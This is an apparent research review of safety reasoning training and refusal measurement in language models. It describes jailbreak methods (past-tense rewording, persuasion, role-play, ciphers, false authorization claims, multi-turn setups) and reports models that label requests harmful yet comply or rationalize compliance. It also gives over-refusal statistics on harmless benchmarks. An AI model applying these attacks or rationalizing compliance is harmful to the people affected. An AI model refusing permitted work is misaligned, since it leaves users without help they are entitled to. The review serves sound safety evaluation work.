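Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment*, first looked for signs that a model has safety knowledge it doesn't use. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on plainly worded harmful requests with short refusals, then tried attacks that were not in the training data. Persuasive prompts succeeded 92% of the time with one answer per prompt. The rate fell to 64% with eight answers per prompt, when an attack counted as failed if any answer was safe. They conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs but that refusal training doesn't reliably bring it out. However, occasional refusals are weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that refused 5% of the time at random would also bring the rate down to about 66% (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

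Their training method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), is a better test of the idea. The researchers put guidelines before each harmful request and had GPT-4o respond. The guidelines asked for step-by-step reasoning, regular reflection with a safety score between 0 and 1 each time, and a final answer that took the scores into account. Two other models checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines and that the answer was a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model learned to reason this way without being told to.

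The table compares SRG with ordinary refusal training on the same 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary requests. Attack success rates are in percent, and only the first row resembles the training data.

| Presentation | 8B, ordinary | 8B, SRG | 70B, ordinary | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak templates written by users | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
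| Pretend cipher with harmful examples | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

Neither version saw a jailbreak in training, so the difference must come from the reasoning or from something that came with it. More ordinary training data did not close the gap. Moving from a smaller dataset to this one raised the success rate of persuasion from 84% to 92% against the 8B model with ordinary training, and lowered it from 72% to 44% against the one with SRG.

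The main omission in Wang, Qin and colleagues' tests is over-refusal. They tested coding, math and tool use, but not whether the model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, so some of SRG's advantage may come from the model being more cautious in general. This is plausible because plain WIFA training, which also has the model write something before it answers, sharply increased over-refusal.

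SRG also did worse than two methods that work on a model's activations. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway, while representation rerouting trains the model to divert activations associated with harmful output. On Llama-3 8B, SRG cut the success rate of past-tense questions from 21% to 6%, while both other methods cut it to 2%. For persuasion, SRG cut the success rate from 32% to 26%, a difference of three prompts out of 50, while rerouting cut it to 4% and latent adversarial training to 2%.

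Wang, Qin and colleagues attribute this to their guidelines, which describe how to reason but don't mention historical framing or the user's intent. They have some evidence that more specific guidance helps. Automatic rewriting succeeded on 68% of requests to the 8B SRG model, mostly by inventing roles or scenarios. Adding one sentence to the prompt about taking safety seriously even in virtual situations cut this to 14%. With the same sentence, the rate for the 8B model with ordinary training stayed at 96%. However, the researchers wrote the sentence after seeing which attacks worked, so the result doesn't show how SRG would handle a kind of attack nobody had anticipated.

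### Training on written policies

OpenAI had already used a related method in its products. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies. The method starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. Given safety-related prompts and the relevant policy, this model writes reasoning that refers to the policy. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the results, so that it learns both the policy and how to apply it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policies scores the answers.

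OpenAI argues that ordinary safety training is limited because models must respond at once and must infer the rules from labeled examples instead of reading them. OpenAI's main example is a request for an untraceable payment method, written in a simple letter-shifting cipher with an instruction not to print the decoded text. o1 decodes the request in its chain of thought, checks it against the policy and refuses.

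This example suggests how reasoning could help with mismatched generalization. Once the model decodes the request, its chain of thought contains a plain English version, the form that safety training covers best. The same could happen if a model restated a Yoruba request in English. Reasoning might also help with the late harm signal that Frank found for a cipher, because the decoded words would pass through every layer again. This is a conjecture that a single selected example can't establish.

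OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that its safety training generalized strongly to unfamiliar situations. The models differ in many ways besides deliberative alignment, so the comparison can't show how much this training contributed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, also points out that people designed the test jailbreaks against models without it.

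Later tests of simple rewording gave worse results. Xu and colleagues got o3 to answer most harmful requests by rephrasing them as questions about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had done the same with the o1 models over repeated attempts. Past-tense questions were also among the attacks SRG handled worst. Reasoning probably helps less here because a question about the past can still look like a history question after careful reading, whereas decoding a cipher reveals what the user wants. A model that interprets the question as innocent will correctly conclude that its policy allows an answer.

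Open versions of the method have spread. *STAR-1* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort requests into eight categories of harm, and had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning about each request with the matching policy in front of it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied six models that learned such reasoning from seven teacher models. It traced the unsafe behavior that remained after training to the base models, and it made attacks succeed less often by generating several answers and choosing among them.

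The benefits may not fully carry over to other languages if all the reasoning in the training data is in English. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* recommends testing whether it helps to translate the reasoning too, but its evidence comes from one model, five languages and an automated judge.

### Recognizing the harm and answering anyway

A model can correctly identify a request as harmful in its reasoning and still give a harmful answer. Wang, Qin and colleagues saw this when they trained versions of SRG with parts of the guidelines missing. The table gives attack success rates in percent for 8B models trained on the smaller dataset.

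| Training | Jailbreak templates | Pretend cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| Plus reflection and safety scores | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Plus an answer based on the scores | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning alone nearly eliminated one attack but had almost no effect on the other. In one example from the third row, the model drafted a harmful reply in the voice of a persona, labeled it extremely harmful, gave it a safety score of 0.0, and then used it as the answer. The last guideline addresses this by making the model check its scores before it answers.

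*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in seven open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models classified requests as harmful or harmless almost perfectly, as did six ordinary chat models, but only the reasoning models gave harmful answers at a high rate. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the models' reasoning. Training on math and code teaches a model to restate a problem and then solve it, and the model does the same with a harmful request.

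Asking the models to analyze the user's intent first was not enough to prevent harmful responses. One model, asked for a sexist email about a colleague, wrote that it would not respond if the instruction was harmful and concluded that the email would be unethical and illegal. It then wrote a sample "since the user has requested" one.

Their remedy, AltTrain, fine-tunes a model on about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The reasoning starts with one sentence about what the user wants, then one about whether the request is harmful and why. It stops there if the request is harmful; otherwise, the model goes on to solve the problem as usual. According to In and colleagues, this made models safer against a range of attacks than longer kinds of safety reasoning did.

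Role-play can also draw harmful answers from models even when their reasoning acknowledges the risk, as in Haiming Qin and colleagues' *Knowing-but-doing* (2026), which Chowdhury and colleagues cite. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes a related failure. The model recognizes a serious risk and makes no excuse for the user, but gives the harmful content with a warning attached, much as Falcon-Mamba did under role-play. A test that looks for signs of concern in the reasoning would count all of these as safety successes.

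### Reasoning towards compliance

In other cases, the reasoning itself gives the model a reason to answer. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful steps in reasoning, calls one pattern intent rationalization, in which the model assumes a charitable explanation of who is asking and why, then uses it to justify an answer. Another is persona adoption, in which the model takes on a role that distances it from its safety training. GPT-5's charitable reading of a past-tense question about extortion looks like the first pattern, though such a reading may sometimes be right.

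Models that pay more attention to a rule may also find more ways to justify breaking it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward misbehavior in models trained to have a particular character and in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. After 120 training steps, an automated judge found arguments that the rule did not apply in the reasoning before 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b, which often gave no justification.

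In about 86% of the character-trained models' seriously harmful answers, the reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24% for gpt-oss-20b. In about 72% of those answers, the reasoning still narrowed the rule to exclude the request, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-20b. Because the character training rewarded misbehavior, these figures don't measure how often a jailbreak has the same effect on a normally trained model. They also don't establish whether the arguments caused the harmful answers or merely accompanied them.

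Reblitz-Richardson tested causation more directly by writing the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The model refused all seven harmless requests tested when the inserted text contained an argument that the request was harmful. When the text contained excuses for requests it had always refused, the model complied with six out of ten, and with five out of ten in a repeat test. The reasoning therefore affects the decision and does not just justify it afterwards.

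The samples are very small, and the model did not write these arguments itself. Other models' decisions may also be harder to change. In Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason before answering, swapping in activations from a harmful request raised the refusal signal, but the reverse swap at the same layer did not clearly lower it. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that Llama commits to refusing early. If a model can change its decision later, it can correct a hasty answer but also abandon a correct refusal.

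### Recognition, computation or coverage?

Training a model to reason about safety can help for at least three reasons. The model may recognize the user's intent better, it may benefit from the extra computation, or its new training data may cover more ways of presenting a harmful request. Most comparisons change more than one of these at once.

The SRG experiments and one comparison in the WIFA study control best for coverage. In the SRG experiments, both versions trained on the same plainly worded requests. In the WIFA comparison, restating the request before answering raised refusal of reworded harmful requests, although the training prompts stayed the same. The gain in both cases can't come from wider coverage. The comparison between o1 and other companies' models doesn't control for coverage.

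To isolate the effect of computation, researchers can keep the weights fixed and vary how much the model reasons. thezvi notes that o1 became somewhat safer when it reasoned more. But in Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests of protective prompts, Qwen3-8B resisted jailbreaks less well with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Switching modes also changes which trained habits the model follows, so even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of computation.

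Still, the length of the reasoning does not seem to be the most important factor. AltTrain uses only about 69 tokens per query, between a quarter and a half of what a model trained on STAR-1 uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also cites work in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) raises the possibility that very long reasoning may even do harm, because it can dilute attention to earlier instructions.

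Better recognition probably explains some of the gains, especially for encoded requests. It can't be the whole explanation, because In and colleagues' reasoning models already recognized harmful requests almost perfectly when asked. They lacked a reliable link between that judgment and the answer, and the last two rows of the SRG table suggest the same problem. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) provides some support without any retraining. It had models reason in three steps about written rules for safety and behavior, and found that any single step helped only a little, while all three together worked best.

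A cleaner experiment would fine-tune four copies of a model on the same prompts and change only the text before each answer:

| Text before the answer | Extra computation | States the intent | Judgment determines the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Unrelated text | Yes | No | No |
| Restatement of the request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restatement, then a verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

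The last three texts would need to be the same length, and harmless requests would need the same treatment as harmful ones. Researchers could then test all four copies on presentations that were not in the training data, pairing each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one.

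## How do current deployed models fare, and how much of that is training?

Most of the training experiments used open models that researchers ran themselves, so any refusal came from the model. A commercial assistant also has a system message and often separate filters that can stop a request before the model answers. Its refusal rate therefore reflects the effects of these additions as well as the model's training.

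### What developers report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company tested the model. *Section 8*, part of a third-party summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of single-turn harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, to which Mythos Preview responded harmfully more than a quarter of the time. It refused only 0.06% of harmless requests.

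The results differed little across seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. That is better than the results for the open models in Wang, Wang and colleagues' tests, where refusal was already much weaker in Korean than in English. But none of the seven languages is as scarce in training data as Yoruba, the language in which refusal failed most often.

Results in later system cards are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, but it accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A false claim of authorization works much like a wrapper, because it gives the model a reason to answer without changing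 what the answer would contain.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that multi-turn results improved for biological weapons but worsened for surveillance and influence operations. A single multi-turn score would hide these opposite changes.

The Fable 5.1 card's section on harmful requests has headings for single-turn harmful requests, single-turn harmless requests and multi-turn conversations. It has none for reworded requests, role-play or many-shot prompts. If the tests include such prompts, their results are averaged with the rest. A model could fail on most role-plays and still score well if role-plays were a small share of the test.

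Government testing doesn't obviously fill this gap. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the card for Anthropic's November models, where tests by the UK's AI Security Institute appear under alignment, separately from the section on harmful requests.

Outside researchers have tested some of the missing presentations, mostly on slightly older models. Past-tense questions and many-shot prompts both still worked on some of those models, but the studies used different requests and judges, so we can't compare their success rates to tell which presentation is most effective.

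### Three layers that can stop a request

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Til Jordan used the status information that providers return with each response to separate three layers of refusal in commercial systems. An input classifier can stop a request before or during the answer, the model can write a refusal, and an output filter can block a finished answer.

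Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models, once each. Two judge models from other companies read the responses, and a response counted as a refusal only if both judges called it one. The table shows some of the results as percentages of each benchmark's prompts. "Blocked" means the input classifier stopped the prompt, and "refused" means the model wrote a refusal.

| Benchmark | Opus 5, blocked | Opus 5, refused | GPT-5.6 Sol, refused | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused | Haiku 4.5, refused |
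|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 17.4 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 32.8 |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 13.0 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 45.2 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 16.3 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 97.4 | 97.8 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful) | 18.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 92.8 | 95.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6 | 59.7 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 98.4 |

Across all the prompts, the classifier blocked 794 requests to Opus 5 and the model itself refused 790, so about half of the system's refusals came from the classifier. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from benchmarks of harmless requests. Among the other systems, classifiers blocked 146 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 to the two Gemini models, and none to Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. Output filters acted only four times in the whole test.

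Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The results on OR-Bench-Hard are consistent with that for the model itself, which refused 6.2% of prompts. But users would also have had prompts blocked by a classifier, which raised the total to 23.6%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19.3%.

Refusal rates on harmful requests can mislead in the other direction. Opus 5 wrote refusals to only 59.7% of HarmBench, the lowest rate in the table, but the classifier had already stopped another 34.6%. The model's own refusal rate on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 59.7%, if it would have answered everything the classifier stopped, to 94.3%, if it would have refused all of it. The published results can't narrow that range. The remaining 5.7% of prompts did not all get harmful answers, since they include partial answers and cases where the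 judges disagreed.

A filter can also hide a failure of refusal to carry over. Suppose a developer tests 100 harmful requests with and without a role-play wrapper and gets these invented results:

| Outcome | Direct request | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier stops the request | 20 | 70 |
| Model refuses | 75 | 10 |
| Model answers | 5 | 20 |

The system as a whole looks fairly robust, stopping 95 of 100 direct requests and 80 of 100 wrapped ones, but it relies on a classifier to block most of the wrapped requests. Of the requests that get past the classifier, the model refuses 75 of 80 direct ones (94%) but only 10 of 30 wrapped ones (33%). Without the classifier, the system would be much less robust to wrapped requests.

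Jordan's prompts were mostly single requests without wrappers, so the study doesn't show how real classifiers respond to role-play. It also describes the systems as they were in August 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 replaced the models in the table as OpenAI's and Google's strongest.

### Changing the product without changing the model

Some systems hand a blocked request to a different model. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the less capable Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics. These safeguards were active in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

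This makes it hard to score Fable 5 as a single model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis included the replacement answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log instead of in the response, so a tester who read only the responses could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

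Developers can also adjust filters at any time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Tests of Fable 5 from before and after that change could therefore give very different refusal rates.

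The system message matters too. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system message of claude.ai, its consumer product, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. It had earlier largely fixed some of Mythos 5's weaknesses in conversations about suicide and child safety by updating that message. Companies that build their own products on the model write their own system messages, so they may not get the same protection.

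*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Sending both the same prompts with the same system message would give an unusually clean measure of what the stronger safeguards add, since any consistent difference in refusal would come from them. However, only approved organizations can use Mythos, and because it has looser safeguards rather than none, the comparison would understate the safeguards' total effect.

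Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. Both results would follow if the model had become more willing to help in general, without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gave a more direct example in May 2026. It reported that when it used a model without the usual safeguards, the model's refusals changed depending on how the same task was framed. The change probably came from the model itself, since the usual filters were absent. But a company's account of its own experience isn't a controlled test, so it can't show how often this happens.

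### The effect of the previous turn

Jordan's main experiment tested whether an earlier exchange changes a model's response to the same question. It used 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has long known about. In some conversations, the user first made a larger request, for a ranking of every agency that claimed to be objectively correct and called anyone who disagreed a fool. In others, the user first asked an ordinary factual question about advertising agencies.

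The final question was identical each time. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model answered it.

| Model | Asked directly | After a factual question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

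Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered at similar rates when asked directly, but the larger request made Opus 5 much more likely to answer and Gemini almost certain not to. A single-turn test would not have shown this difference, and averaging the two models' rates would have hidden most of it.

Part of the effect on Opus 5 came from conversations in which it had already partly answered the larger request. In the conversations where it had refused, Jordan still found a gain of 27 to 34 percentage points, depending on how the questions were weighted.

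To check whether any refusal would have the same effect, Jordan started other conversations with a large request on an unrelated topic. Opus 5 still became more likely to answer, by 17 points, but five of the nine models became less likely to answer. All nine were more willing to answer after a refused request on the same topic than after one on an unrelated topic, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for two of them.

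These results show that refusal depends on the preceding conversation, but they are weak evidence about harmful requests. Opus 5 had mostly declined the 60 questions because it would be guessing, not because an answer would be dangerous. Jordan repeated the experiment with prompts that models had refused in public benchmarks. Most of these prompts asked for usable content such as instructions or code. This time, the larger request didn't significantly increase compliance on any model, and the harmless opening question no longer reduced it.

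### How scoring can mislead

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for typical opening phrases, such as an apology. Jordan compared this method with the judges' verdicts on all benchmark prompts except those a classifier had blocked. The table gives the refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Phrase matching | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8 | 20.9 |
| Opus 5 | 7.0 | 11.5 |

By phrase matching, GPT-5 mini refused almost five times as often as Opus 5, but according to the judges, it refused less than twice as often. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 tended to refuse in a conversational way that phrase matching missed.

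This kind of error could easily distort a comparison between presentations. During a role-play, a model may refuse in its character's voice, which phrase matching would count as compliance. It may also begin with a disclaimer and then help, as Falcon-Mamba did, which phrase matching would count as a refusal.

Jordan checked the judges by reading 100 responses without seeing their verdicts. Most came from cases where the judges were likely to make errors. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of the responses, and Jordan agreed with them on 81 of those. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges saw a refusal or a partial answer where Jordan saw compliance, so the judged refusal rates may be slightly too high.

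Whether a model counts as always refusing the same prompt can depend on the scoring rule. Jordan took each harmless prompt that a model had refused and sent it four more times. Under the study's main scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a mixture of refusals and answers to 1.9% of these prompts. Other reasonable ways of handling the judges' disagreements gave figures from 1.1% to 29.1%.

### Benchmarks that vary the presentation

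Some benchmarks test more than plain requests. SORRY-Bench (2024) rewrites its harmful requests in 20 other forms, including slang, persuasive appeals, ciphers and translations. SG-Bench (2024) varies the kind of prompt and adds tasks in which the model judges whether something is safe. These tasks are useful because a model can recognize harm and still give a harmful answer.

Neither benchmark settles whether models refuse based on a request's intent. SORRY-Bench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request written in cipher or framed as a persuasive appeal would do well on it. Both benchmarks have also been public for two years, so developers may have trained on similar prompts. A good score could then reflect familiarity with those forms.

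A better test would extend the matched test to many presentations, with the same set of requests in each, and include these features:

| Feature | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A harmless twin for every harmful request | The model may be refusing the wrapper |
| Some presentations kept out of training | The model may have learned particular wrappers |
| Separate runs for the model alone, with its system message, and in the full product | Filters and instructions may account for the refusals |
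| Judges who read the whole answer and compare it with the direct request | A disclaimer may precede harmful help, or the rewording may have changed the intent |

For each presentation, testers would report how often the model on its own still refuses harmful requests and still answers their harmless counterparts. The higher both rates are, including on presentations absent from training, the more closely refusal follows the intent of the request.

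Only the developer can run a commercial model without its filters or check which ways of presenting a harmful request its training included. Outside testers could write new presentations and keep them private until after the test, but they would need the developer's help to separate the effects of training from those of the filters.

After selecting the direct requests that a model refuses, testers should also send them again, because some of the first refusals will have happened by chance. Jordan found a large effect of this kind in a set of prompts chosen because models sometimes refused them and sometimes answered. The models complied 42.3% of the time during selection but only 23.1% when they received the same prompts again.

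Adding more questions reduces the margin of error more than repeating the same ones. In Jordan's experiment with 60 questions, going from one conversation per question to ten reduced the margin for Opus 5 from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. With ten conversations per question, going from 10 questions to 60 reduced it from 19.4 to 8.7.
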